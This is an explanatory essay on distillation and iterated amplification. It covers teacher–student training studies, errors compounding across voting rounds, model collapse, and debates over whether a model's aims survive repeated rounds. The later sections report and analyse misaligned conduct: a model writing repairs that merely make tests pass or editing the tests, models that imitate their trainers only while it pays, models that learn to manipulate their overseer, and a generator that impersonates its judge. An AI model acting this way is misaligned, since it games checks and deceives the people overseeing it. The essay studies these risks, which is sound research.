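A second concern is that the teacher's scores become unreliable when the student's text is very unlike its own. *Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that a teacher was much less certain about the next token in a student's failed solutions. In its method, the teacher takes over when the student writes a token outside the teacher's top choices, and the student resumes once the teacher writes a token among the student's top choices. With one pair of models, this raised average accuracy by 3.3 percentage points over ordinary on-policy distillation.

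Zhao and Yu (2026), in *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer*, argue that drift is only part of the problem for agents. They took the situations in which a student's choices differed most from the teacher's and had the teacher continue from each one eight times. The teacher completed 44.2% of simulated household tasks, compared with the student's 39.9%, and 27.5% of science tasks, compared with 18.6%. These margins are modest, but the teacher could evidently still complete tasks from these situations.

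The teacher's scores were the weaker part. Looking around once more is reasonable at almost any moment, so the teacher's probabilities did not penalize it, and students kept running out of turns. To fix this, Zhao and Yu put one of the teacher's successful continuations into its context, which lowered the scores for stalling. They then trained a copy of the teacher to give these new scores without the continuation. A 4-billion-parameter student completed 81.9% of household tasks when trained with the retrained copy, compared with 65.8% when trained with the original teacher. The original teacher itself completed 63.1%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

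### Taking the instructions away

The repair is a form of context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if a certain text were in its context when it isn't. Anthropic's researchers introduced the method in 2021. They wrote a long prompt of sample conversations with a polite, honest assistant, then trained the model to give the same token probabilities without the prompt. The trained model behaved about as well as the prompted one and no longer had to process the prompt with every question.

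In Anthropic's constitutional AI (2022), a model answers a request designed to provoke a harmful response, criticises its answer using one of a set of written principles, and rewrites it. Anthropic then fine-tunes the model on the request and the final rewrite, leaving out the principle and the criticism. In a second stage, a model uses the principles to choose the better of two answers, and its choices supply the reward for reinforcement learning. Human raters judged the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human judgements of harm.

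In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI described in 2024, the demonstrations include the reasoning. A model receives a request together with the relevant safety policy, reasons about how the policy applies, and answers. Another model, which also has the policy, filters the results. The developers delete the policy from the request but keep the reasoning that refers to it, so a model trained on these examples learns to recall the policy and apply it to new cases. Reinforcement learning follows. OpenAI reported that its o1 models resisted more attempts to get around their rules and refused fewer harmless requests.

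Constitutional AI's first stage trains on final answers, so the student has to act on the principles without working through them. A student trained by deliberative alignment can work through a hard case before answering, and people can read how it applied the policy, although the written reasoning may not determine the answer. With both methods, the demonstrations can be better than the model's unaided answers without any person writing them, but they can also pass on traits of the teacher that nobody would notice in the text.

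Principles are well suited to this kind of training because they are the same for every request, so the network can store them. A worked solution applies to only one problem. If the teacher's advantage is having that solution, the student gains a general skill only if it can learn from the teacher's scores how to find such solutions.

### When the teacher has the solution

Several groups tested this in 2026 with on-policy self-distillation. The student solves a problem, and a frozen copy of the same model scores the attempt with a worked solution in its context. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, tried it on five models that already reasoned at length, and all five got worse at competition mathematics. For the smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, they also compared different teachers:

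| Teacher | Student's average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 37.2% |
| Larger model with the problem only | 39.2% |
| Larger model with the worked solution | 35.0% |
| Copy of the student with the worked solution | 30.8% |

Giving the teacher the solution made its scores harm the students instead of helping them. Someone who has the solution has no reason to hesitate. The teacher's scores had encouraged words such as "wait" and "maybe", which often begin a correction, but with the solution they discouraged them. The trained students wrote fewer of these words, even though they had no solution to rely on and still needed to check their work. Giving the teacher only the final answer did less harm.

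A student develops different habits depending on what the teacher's context contains. *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* (2026) reports that when the context included the model's own earlier reasoning, the student's reasoning grew longer over training and accuracy was highest. Without that earlier reasoning, the student's reasoning shrank towards nothing.

Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, looked for where the information gets lost. They selected 44 problems that Qwen3-4B had failed in all 12 attempts. The model solved them 64.2% of the time with the worked solution in its context and 1.1% without it. It could also usually finish a solution correctly after a mistake. But when the researchers asked whether a partial solution was correct so far, models of three sizes caught only 13% to 26% of those that contained a mistake. Having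 the solution helped the teacher get the right answer, but didn't enable it to reliably spot where the student had gone wrong.

The students improved in some settings, but not because of the solutions. The largest gains came when the teacher scored in the mode normally used for extended thinking and the student answered with that mode off. Students whose teacher was given only the problem did better than those whose teacher was also given the solution, by 15.2 points at 4 billion parameters and 8.6 points at 8 billion. Without this comparison, a developer would have attributed the whole gain to the solutions.

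### What resists compression

Training seems to replace extra computation most easily when that computation goes into choosing among answers. The students trained by Lee and Liang mostly did better with one call than the original models did with the full checking procedure. Even the smallest student, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 12.7% on AIME, compared with 10.7% for the procedure. But the 8-billion-parameter student kept only about half of the procedure's gain on the same test (k = 0.47). These estimates are noisy, but the overall result makes sense because the original model could already write the good answers. The students could still reason at length, so the training had replaced only the repeated attempts and checks.

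Shortening the reasoning is more difficult. In the study by Kaur and colleagues, student models scored the same as before training or better when limited to 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, but the same or worse when allowed 32,000 or more. They wrote less after training, so they benefited less from the higher limit. Testing them only on short answers would have made the training look successful.

Qiu and Agarwal's results come closer to showing that the benefits of extended thinking can carry over to a mode without it. However, a model can still write out steps in its visible answer when the thinking mode is off, so the student may have moved its reasoning there.

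A small student may also be unable to learn from long reasoning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "small model learnability gap", in which small students do not consistently benefit from long reasoning and do better with shorter reasoning from smaller teachers. The most capable teacher is therefore not always the best one for a given student.

Some tasks may have no quick method to learn. A network does a limited amount of computation per token, so it can answer a new question immediately only if a short calculation leads to the answer. X learned such shortcuts in the permutation task, though it stayed somewhat less accurate than the team it copied. No such shortcut is known for factoring enormous numbers. A student trained on a million such numbers and their factors could memorise the list and still be unable to factor a new number.

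Go falls in between, since AlphaGo Zero's network played very well without search but much better with it. For tasks like these, developers can distil the method instead of its results, though the student must then carry out the method again for every question. *Recursive Language Models*, for example, trained a small model to coordinate copies of itself.

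## How errors grow or shrink over repeated rounds

Each round builds on the previous model's mistakes as well as its abilities. Suppose an answer needs ten correct subanswers, and the model gets each one wrong 1% of the time. The combined answer is then wrong with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. If training copies this performance exactly, and the next round combines ten such answers, the result is wrong 63% of the time, and after a third round it is almost always wrong.

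This arithmetic assumes that one wrong part makes the whole answer wrong. That is true of the permutation task, where a single wrong move leads to the wrong seat, but a transit plan may still be sound with one bad estimate out of ten. The calculation is therefore pessimistic for tasks like the transit plan, but realistic for long proofs and programs.

### Redundancy and its threshold

Engineers often deal with unreliable parts by doing everything three times and taking the majority result. If each attempt errs independently with a small probability e, the majority is wrong with probability about 3e², because any of the three pairs could fail together. An answer with ten such parts is then wrong with probability about 30e², which is smaller than e only if e is below about 1/30, or 3.3%.

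| Error rate at the start | Votes per part | After one level | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 3 | 0.30% | 0.027% | 0.0002% |
| 5% | 3 | 7.0% | 13% | 39% |

The threshold for e depends on the number of parts and the number of votes per part. With 100 parts and three votes per part, it is about 1/300. With five votes per part, the majority is wrong with probability about 10e³, and the threshold for ten parts rises to about 1/10.

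Training between levels saves a lot of computation. Three attempts at each of ten parts take 30 calls, so four levels without any training would take 30⁴, or 810,000, calls per answer. If the developer trains a new model after each level, every level takes 30. But training adds errors of its own. If it adds an error d in each round, the error changes according to

new e = 30e² + d

If d is 0.5%, an error rate that starts low settles at about 0.6%. If d is above 1/120, or 0.83%, the error rate grows from round to round, whatever its starting value. A single very large amplification step followed by one training step would add d only once, but it would require all the compute of the untrained tree.

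The voting procedure can also fail. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, studied circuits built from unreliable components, a problem that the mathematician John von Neumann posed in 1952. If each of three inputs is wrong with probability a, and the component that takes the majority errs with probability ε, its output is wrong with probability

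(1 − ε) · (3a² − 2a³) + ε · (1 − 3a² + 2a³)

For a = 10% and ε = 5%, the output's error rate is 7.5%, a modest improvement. Once ε reaches 1/6, the output is less reliable than the inputs for every a below one half. Hajek and Weller proved in 1991 that no other tree-shaped arrangement of three-input components avoids this limit. Evans and Schulman extended the result to larger odd numbers of inputs, and their formula gives a limit of about 23% for five inputs.

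A program that counts identical answers rarely miscounts. But if the answers are essays or plans, a model has to judge which ones agree, and its mistakes correspond to ε.

### Repeating the same vote

These calculations all assume independent errors. But a model may get some questions wrong more than half the time, and voting lowers accuracy on those questions, as the formula for a single vote of three showed.

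Suppose a test has only yes-or-no questions. The model starts out 80% accurate on half of them and 40% accurate on the other half. In every round, the developer takes the majority of three answers to each question and trains the model to reproduce the result perfectly.

| Round | Half that starts at 80% | Half that starts at 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 89.6% | 35.2% | 62.4% |
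| 2 | 97.0% | 28.4% | 62.7% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 19.7% | 59.7% |
| 4 | 100.0% | 10.1% | 55.0% |

Average accuracy rises for two rounds, then falls towards 50%, where the model is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the other half. Meanwhile, the chance that two of its answers to the same question agree rises from 60% to 91%. A developer who tracked only agreement would think the model was steadily improving, and would need an answer key to know to stop after round 2.

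The example assumes perfect training, so faulty training can't explain the decline. Four rounds of three votes amount to one nested vote over 81 answers from the original model, so the later rounds add no information about which answers are right.

Taken across the whole test, the copies' errors are correlated: if one copy gets a question wrong, it is probably one of the harder questions, and the others are more likely to get it wrong too. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of N voters who are right, where p is their average accuracy and ρ the correlation between any two of them:

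variance = [p(1 − p) / N] · [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

As N grows, the variance shrinks to zero if the voters are independent (ρ = 0) and otherwise levels off at p(1 − p)ρ. In the example with 80% and 40%, ρ is 1/6 at the start, so by this measure 100 voters are equivalent to only 5.7 independent ones, and adding more voters can't raise that number above six.

Polling different models does not necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a checker that always recognized the right answer could have scored far higher than the vote.

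### Reliability amplification

Christiano recognised in 2016 that amplification could make a model more capable and less reliable at the same time. He proposed a companion procedure, reliability amplification, to run alongside it. He treats an unreliable policy as a mixture that behaves well with probability 1 − ε and like an adversary with probability ε. The procedure for a single decision has four steps:

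1. Draw three copies of the policy independently.
2. Let them discuss the decision, and have each one propose an action.
3. Let each copy approve as many of the three proposals as it likes.
4. Choose at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

The chance that exactly one of the three copies is bad is about 3ε, while the chance that two or more are bad is only about 3ε², so the usual danger is a single bad copy. If r is the chance that the bad copy's proposal wins, the procedure fails with probability of about 3εr + 3ε². If the good copies cannot tell good proposals from bad ones, r is 1/3 and the failure rate stays at about ε. If they can bring r down to 1/9, the failure rate falls to about ε/3. In the best case, r is zero and only the 3ε² term remains.

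Ordinary redundant computation relies on all working copies agreeing on one right answer, but most decisions have many acceptable answers. In Christiano's example, a policy picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. If copies that give different good answers cannot recognise each other's answers as good, no procedure can reduce the failure rate below 1%.

Long tasks make consensus harder. Suppose three copies of a model are each planning a different design for a bridge. If they vote for the first step of one design, only the copy that proposed that design can continue it, and the other two cannot take over if that copy later fails. The copies therefore have to write a shared plan detailed enough for any of them to carry out.

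The copies also need roughly equal abilities. A much more capable bad copy could win the argument, and even if its own proposal lost, it could steer the others towards another proposal that looked good but had a flaw they would miss. Since the probability that at least one of three copies is bad is about 3ε, consulting three would then be riskier than using one.

Discussion takes time away from the work, so Christiano expects each use of the procedure to cost some capability. Let amplification add Δ′ to capability and make failures R′ times as common, and let reliability amplification subtract Δ and make failures R times rarer. Some combination of the two improves both capability and reliability if

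Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

For example, suppose amplification raises capability by 4 points and makes failures ten times as common, while reliability amplification lowers capability by 1 point and makes failures three times rarer. Using amplification once and reliability amplification three times leaves the model 1 point more capable, with failures 2.7 times rarer (27/10). If reliability amplification lowered capability by 2 points, no combination would both raise capability and make failures rarer. Christiano thought the condition plausible but far from certain. It is easiest to meet when failures are already rare and reliability amplification roughly squares their probability.

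He also noted that training on scores is less fragile here than training on demonstrations. If an overseer gives arbitrary scores between 0 and 1 in a random 1% of cases, the average score of any behaviour changes by at most 0.01, and training should still steer the model away from very bad actions.

The weakest assumption is that copies fail at random. If a question makes almost every copy fail, at least two of three copies will usually fail, and the procedure makes failure more likely. Christiano treated such inputs as a separate problem. Over many rounds, they are probably a more serious problem than random errors, which redundancy removes.

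### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested redundancy on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Earlier work had found that reasoning models working alone usually failed beyond five or six disks.

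The researchers used a separate call to the small model GPT-4.1-mini for each move. The prompt contained a correct strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and the model replied with the next move and the resulting positions. A program collected replies until one led every other by k votes, then passed it on. If a single reply is right with probability p, and all wrong replies agree (the worst case), the winner is right with probability

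1 / [1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k]

Raising this to the power 1,048,575 gives the chance of a perfect solution:

| Error rate of a single reply | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 35% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 34% | 98.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 97.6% |

The lead k required for a given chance of success grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a small increase in k is enough for a much longer task, and the total cost grows only slightly faster than the number of steps. However, each step must be small. If each call had to produce many moves, two calls would rarely give exactly the same sequence, and the expected cost would grow exponentially with the number of moves per call.

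With k = 3, the system made every move correctly. In an earlier test on 10,000 randomly chosen positions, GPT-4.1-mini ran twice and never failed at the same position in both runs, which suggested that its errors were nearly independent. But in the full run, one move needed 18 rounds of voting, and more moves than expected had wrong answers in both of the first two votes.

Meyerson and colleagues reduced these shared errors by discarding replies that were too long or in the wrong format. The error rate was around 0.1% for short replies but around 10% for replies longer than about 700 tokens. When a program tried to repair badly formatted replies instead of discarding them, more moves had two wrong votes. Bad formatting was often a sign of confused reasoning, so discarding those replies was safer than repairing them.

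This is strong evidence that redundancy can control random errors over a very long task, but much weaker evidence about amplification in general. People supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, every step had one right answer, and a short ordinary program could have solved the puzzle. The experiment also did not include training a model on the result, so it did not test whether reliability survives distillation.

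### A few hard steps

The same method failed on a much shorter puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two groups of n counters swap places along a row by sliding and jumping. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the correct strategy and had them make each move in a separate call. With OpenAI's o4-mini, this approach failed beyond n = 11, which takes 143 moves.

The problem came from a few moves on which o4-mini was wrong more than half the time from n = 12 onwards. Its error rate on most moves was close to zero. Voting cannot fix a move that is usually answered wrongly. If the right reply has a probability of 40% and a single wrong reply has the other 60%, requiring a lead of three votes gives the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten gives it less than 2% of the time. In the Towers of Hanoi, by contrast, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every move with up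 to 12 disks.

Strict decomposition made it impossible to recover from an error, because each call received only the current position and could not detect an earlier mistake. Pushkin and Abbé therefore had the model write out eight moves at a time when its replies disagreed, starting from the current position and from the one before. The program discarded any sequence that contradicted the moves already made, then chose the disputed move by a vote among the remaining sequences.

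Looking ahead slightly lowered o4-mini's accuracy on easy moves but improved it on the hardest ones, perhaps because a bad move leads to visible trouble a few moves later. With this method, o4-mini could solve puzzles up to n = 13, or 195 moves. However, the program looks ahead only when the first replies disagree, so it accepts a wrong move if they all propose it.

Different models had trouble with different moves, so Pushkin and Abbé suggest that combining models might help. The questions on Colombian law showed the opposite pattern, so this depends on the task. Models may all choose the same wrong option on a question but make different mistakes when following a known procedure.

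### Training repeatedly on unfiltered output

Repeated training can also damage a model when nobody combines answers or takes votes. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied generations of models that each learn from the previous one's output. They trace model collapse to three sources of error:

- A finite sample leaves out some of what the model could have produced.
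- The next model may be unable to represent the data exactly.
- The training procedure may not find the best fit, even with unlimited data.

Sampling alone can cause collapse. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions a rare bird, and each model writes 1,000 sentences to train the next. The bird is missing from the first set with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it is missing, a model that fits the set exactly will never mention the bird, and neither will its successors. Rare things disappear first, and eventually all 1,000 sentences are the same.

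The researchers proved a similar result for repeatedly fitting a bell curve to a fixed number of samples from the previous curve. The spread eventually shrinks to zero, while the centre can drift far from its starting point. If the data were people's heights, everyone in a late enough generation would have the same height, which would probably differ from the original average.

"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" describes an experiment with OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. The fine-tuned model read each block of 64 tokens and wrote the next 64, using a search that favours probable text. The next generation trained on this output, a dataset as large as the original. Later generations became worse at predicting real articles, although they still learned part of the task. They increasingly wrote text to which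 the first model assigned high probability, along with some errors that the first model would never have produced. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the decline was minor.

The experiment included distillation but no useful amplification. The model did not answer questions, no step favored accurate text over inaccurate text, and searching for probable wording tended to reduce variety.

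### Keeping the original data

In many model collapse experiments, each generation's output replaces the earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with adding each new dataset to all the old ones. They trained small language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories, had each model write a dataset as large as the original, then trained a new model from scratch.

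Replacing the data made the models worse at predicting the original stories, and a low sampling temperature sped up the decline. With accumulated data, later models did as well as earlier ones or better. Models trained on equally large but entirely synthetic datasets still got worse, though more slowly, so having more data explains only part of the benefit.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "original" stories in this experiment, so the result suggests that a fixed reference can prevent drift even if no person wrote it. But such a reference would also preserve any mistakes it contained.

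The researchers explain the difference with linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Let E be the first model's error. After n models the error is

replacing: E · n

accumulating: E · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) ≤ E · π²/6

Replacement adds a full share of new noise every time. With accumulation, the i-th dataset makes up only 1/i of the total, and squaring this share gives the 1/i² in the sum. Replacing the old data with ever larger synthetic datasets falls in between, with terms of 1/i:

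| Models trained | Replace, same size | Replace, growing size | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 × E | 1.0 × E | 1.0 × E |
| 10 | 10.0 × E | 2.9 × E | 1.5 × E |
| 100 | 100.0 × E | 5.2 × E | 1.6 × E |

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the result beyond linear regression. Accumulation was less successful with images of faces, where the error still rose, though slowly, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

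*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict these findings, but much of the disagreement is about how to define collapse. It concludes that collapse generally persists in mixtures of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero, and that the harm tends to be greater for larger models when the synthetic data are far from the real data. It compares training on a mixture with training on the same total amount of purely real data, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error grows without limit. An error that stays at 1.6 times E therefore counts as collapse only under the first, stricter definition. *Position* (2025), which examines the different meanings of the term, points out that with accumulation the error stays bounded even though the real share falls towards zero.

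Developers can also collect fresh data as they go. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) derives how much weight new real data need to prevent collapse when they are mixed with the previous model's output. Iterated amplification has a comparable built-in safeguard, since the human expert keeps contributing new records throughout training.

In the regression analysis, none of these remedies makes a model better than its first version, and even accumulation leaves the error above E. Success is also measured by how closely a model matches the original data, whereas amplification is supposed to depart from those data when it finds something better. By this measure, AlphaGo Zero would have looked worse than the network trained on human games, even though it beat that network.

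### Filtering between rounds

Training only on synthetic data does not always cause collapse, although *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) states that collapse becomes inevitable. AlphaGo Zero improved for weeks by training only on its own games, and the rules of Go determined who won each one. The paper's warning fits unfiltered output much better than output that has been checked.

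| Experiment | Work on each training example | Filter or outside signal | Result over the rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | One continuation of a text | None | Worse |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues, replacing data | One story | None | Worse |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues, accumulating data | One story | None, but original stories kept | Steady or slightly better |
| Qi and colleagues | Eight solutions per puzzle | The model's own verdicts | Better, then nearly level |
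| Singh and colleagues | 32 or 64 solutions per problem | Known answers or unit tests | Better, but worse in the second round of programming |
| AlphaGo Zero | A search before each move | The rules of Go | Better for weeks |

Unlike the first three experiments, the last three resemble the amplify-and-distil loop. Collapse research is still relevant to the loop because a filter can stop working after one round.

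Suppose 20% of a model's answers are right, and a checker accepts every right answer and 30% of the wrong ones. After filtering, 45% are right. If the developer trains a model that reproduces this mixture and filters its answers again, the result depends on why the checker accepted the wrong ones:

| Checker's mistakes | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New random mistakes each time | 20% | 45% | 74% | 90% |
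| The same kinds of wrong answer always pass | 20% | 45% | 45% | 45% |

If the checker's mistakes are random, each round multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by 1/0.3, or about 3.3. If the checker has fixed blind spots, the first round removes every wrong answer it can detect, and it accepts the rest in every later round. A checker that shares the model's misconceptions would tend towards fixed blind spots.

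Training data can lose variety even when a perfect check removes every incorrect solution. Suppose each attempt by a model has a 90% chance of solving an easy question and a 1% chance of solving a hard one, and half the questions are hard. With eight attempts per question, nearly every easy question yields a correct solution, but only 8% of the hard ones do. If the developer keeps one solution per question, the hard questions supply about 7% of the demonstrations. As in Shumailov and colleagues' experiments, rare material disappears first, although everything that remains here is correct. Developers can counter this by making more attempts at hard questions or keeping earlier solutions to them.

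Repeated training without a filter can have outcomes other than loss of variety. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* predicts that successive learners can settle on a more orderly dataset, whose regular patterns make generalising easier. The analysis covers only simplified networks, and an orderly dataset may still be wrong.

### Where the gains stop

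The knights-and-knaves experiments by Qi and colleagues show how quickly the gains can fade when the model judges its own answers. The 4B model went through three rounds. The researchers tried four thresholds for accepting a solution in every round, and the table gives the best result:

| Round | Average score | Gain | Puzzles with 6–8 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 31.0% | – | 10.3% |
| 1 | 40.7% | 9.7 points | 17.5% |
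| 2 | 43.3% | 2.6 points | 20.3% |
| 3 | 44.1% | 0.8 points | 19.7% |

Choosing the best of four thresholds makes the later rounds look better than they were. Three of the four versions of round 3 scored lower than the model they started from, and the four averaged 42.4%, so the third round probably achieved nothing. The early slowdown may have occurred because more of the model's remaining mistakes were ones it could not detect. A decline in its judgement doesn't explain the slowdown, because the model had become somewhat better at judging solutions after the first round.

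Scores improved again when the researchers replaced the model's own verdicts with correct ones from an answer key. The score rose from 40.7% to 53.2% when they did this in the second round, and from 43.3% to 52.6% when they waited until the third. A model of this size could therefore learn more from these puzzles than the plateau suggested.

The reverse order was less successful. After a first round that used the answer key, a second round that used the model's own verdicts on harder puzzles left its score between 45.4% and 48.0%, depending on the threshold, close to the 46.6% it had already reached. Starting with a better model was not enough to make the self-judged loop productive.

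These results come from small models on one type of puzzle, and larger models may sustain more rounds. But progress resumed with help from an answer key, as it did for Wu and Raghunathan's stalled model, and many of the tasks that iterated amplification was meant to handle don't have one.

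## Whether the model's aims survive the rounds

An answer key shows which of a model's answers are right, but not what the model would do when the right answer differs from the one that satisfies the checker. Two models might repair faulty programs equally well, though one writes the repair the user would want and the other writes whatever makes the tests pass. With good tests, both produce the same repairs, so a developer collects the same demonstrations from both. They behave differently only when the tests have a loophole or the model can edit the tests.

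A model's aim here means the outcome that its behaviour tends to bring about across many situations, whatever happens inside the network. More training usually helps a model that fails to reach the intended outcome because it lacks skill, but more skill makes a model with the wrong aim better at bringing about a different outcome. Reading demonstrations may not reveal the problem. If a model behaves badly in one situation in 10,000, a developer who reads 1,000 randomly chosen demonstrations has about a 90% chance of seeing no bad behaviour.

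### The induction argument

Christiano hopes that good aims can pass from each model to the next, much as a mathematical proof by induction extends a result from one number to the next:

1. The human H is well-meaning, and so is the first model, which copies H.
2. If the current model is well-meaning, so is the amplified system of H and many copies of it.
3. The amplified system is more capable than the new model it trains, so it can oversee the training and make sure that the new model is well-meaning too.
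4. Repeating steps 2 and 3 gives a well-meaning model at every level of ability.

A "well-meaning" model, in the narrow sense used here, tries to do what its user wants, though it may misjudge what that is. Christiano also wants models to be corrigible, meaning that they help the user and let the user correct them or switch them off. In his preferred version, training rewards actions that the overseer would approve of at the time. An overseer would obviously disapprove of an attempt to take control, even if it could not say exactly what people value.

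A reader's comment on AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong's critique, *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, argues that corrigibility might survive training better than a full set of human values, because a model with slightly wrong values has a reason to resist correction, while a model with a slightly wrong idea of helpfulness would probably still accept it. The commenter warns that this advantage may not be real, and that the argument fails from the start if the human, H, doesn't want to defer to the user, as a religious fanatic might not.

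### Well-meaning parts and the whole

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, challenged step 2 in 2018. He argued that kind people could operate the parts of a computing machine by hand, each replacing symbols according to a rule, without any of them knowing that the machine was designing a weapon.

Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that requires an understanding of calculus. If every copy works for one day and starts out knowing only arithmetic, no copy will understand the method. The team could use it only by following a procedure that none of the copies understands, so their good intentions would not influence what the procedure was for. Christiano's example of the relativity textbook raised a similar doubt about what such a team could do, but Yudkowsky's concern is who would be in control if it succeeded.

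Christiano agrees that good parts do not guarantee a good whole. But he thinks bad aims arise from particular kinds of optimisation, such as a search for whatever earns the highest rating, and that a team that becomes more capable without such a search has nothing pushing it towards bad aims. He also accepts that well-meaning copies could set up a harmful search, which would leave the original problem unsolved.

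The two men therefore disagree mainly about whether people can divide difficult thinking into steps that somebody understands. Christiano proposed looking for simple tasks on which they would predict different results and running the experiments. Ought's trials and the tests of recursive language models do not settle this disagreement, because they measured whether teams reached the right answer, not whether any member could have noticed a harmful purpose.

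### Inexact imitation

Yudkowsky saw the most promise in imitating a person exactly, because a perfect copy of a good person would have no hidden aims. Ordinary training lacks this advantage. It is easy to check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to check that it does nothing else. A program that also secretly used the computer's memory to send phone signals would get the same score for solved cubes.

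He doubted that a model could imitate a person exactly. Imitating a Go master so well that scholars could not tell the difference is harder than beating him. A system that could imitate a whole person would therefore already be extremely powerful, and its developers would need some way to trust it before the first round. If the imitation is inexact, its safety depends on the kind of error. A copy that is a little less clever than the original may be safe, but one that only seems human to a human judge could differ in any way the judge cannot detect.

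Christiano replied that he did not expect exact imitation either. He would rely on an overseer that is more capable than the model and has some insight into its internal workings, and on methods for finding situations where the model is likely to behave badly. He called both problems hard and said that if either proved impossible to solve, he would largely give up hope for the approach. He also thought that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be too much, because the method has to compete with less careful ones.

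Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, examined the same weakness in 2020 by separating what training rewards from what the model learns. If imitation succeeds perfectly at every round, the training target is as good as HCH, the endless tree of people consulting copies of themselves. But a model with low loss may have learned to answer as the team would, or it may have some other aim and imitate the team only because that is useful during training. Both models would have the same loss on the training questions, so they can't be distinguished by their loss.

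Hubinger would therefore add oversight during training. The amplified system would periodically use tools for reading a network's internal workings to check the current model for signs of deception or other dangerous behaviour. These checks need to catch deception before the model can hide it. They also need tools that can reliably recognise deception, which imitation does not provide.

### Small departures at every step

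Armstrong's main objection is that whether a model behaves well depends on what it is asked to do and what it is able to do. A spam filter is harmless as long as it can only sort messages. An overseer may be able to confirm that the next model behaves well on the current model's tasks, using only the policies available to the current model. But the induction argument needs the next model to behave well on its own tasks with its own policies, including tasks and policies that no earlier model had.

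A commenter on a later essay by Armstrong gave the example of a model whose aims don't include limiting its electricity use, and which uses ten times as much after each round. If it starts at one watt, it reaches 10 gigawatts after ten rounds. The fault is there from the start, but in the early rounds the model uses too little electricity for anyone to object.

According to Armstrong, Christiano later clarified that a model must avoid bad actions and also judge its successor in a way that preserves this property. Armstrong accepted that such a property would pass from each model to the next by induction, but he doubted that anyone could find one simple enough to establish in the first model and strong enough to make the last model safe.

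Even a small chance of failure in each round adds up over many rounds. If good aims have a 99.9% chance of surviving each round, they have about a 90% chance of surviving 100 rounds and a 37% chance of surviving 1,000. Smaller steps may make each round safer but require more rounds, which is the same trade-off as in the chain of overseers that Engels and colleagues studied.

This calculation assumes that nothing ever corrects a departure. *My confusions with Paul's agenda* describes the disagreement as one about whether corrigibility is a stable or an unstable equilibrium. A simple model shows the difference. Let d be the distance between a model's aims and the intended ones, and suppose each round multiplies the existing distance by c and adds one unit of new error:

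new d = c · d + 1

| Effect of a round on existing error | c | d after 10 rounds | d after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects a fifth of it | 0.8 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| Leaves it unchanged | 1.0 | 10 | 20 |
| Enlarges it by a fifth | 1.2 | 26 | 187 |

Christiano hopes that a corrigible model would help its overseer find and repair its faults, which would put c below 1. Armstrong instead describes the rounds as "a random walk in the space of minds", with each step guided by imperfect local tests.

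He also thinks the steps may not be random. Suppose H runs many copies and stops as soon as one proposes a plan that H likes. Training on these plans favours models that win H's approval quickly, and after a few rounds the models may be very good at manipulating H. By then H also depends on them for summaries and predictions, and even strictly true summaries can steer H's decisions. Kenton and colleagues saw something similar on a small scale when they trained a generator without a critic. The generator learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge.

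Armstrong thought developers could patch each such problem but would never know whether they had found them all. He was more hopeful about stopping early. For example, a team built on the tenth model might be better than people at working out how to define human preferences, and people could then use its answer to design a safe system in some other way.

### Inputs that defeat every copy

Reliability amplification does not help with inputs that make every copy fail, such as a text written by an attacker or an unusually persuasive bad argument. For these, Christiano proposes security amplification, which divides the input into pieces so small that no copy sees enough of it to be misled.

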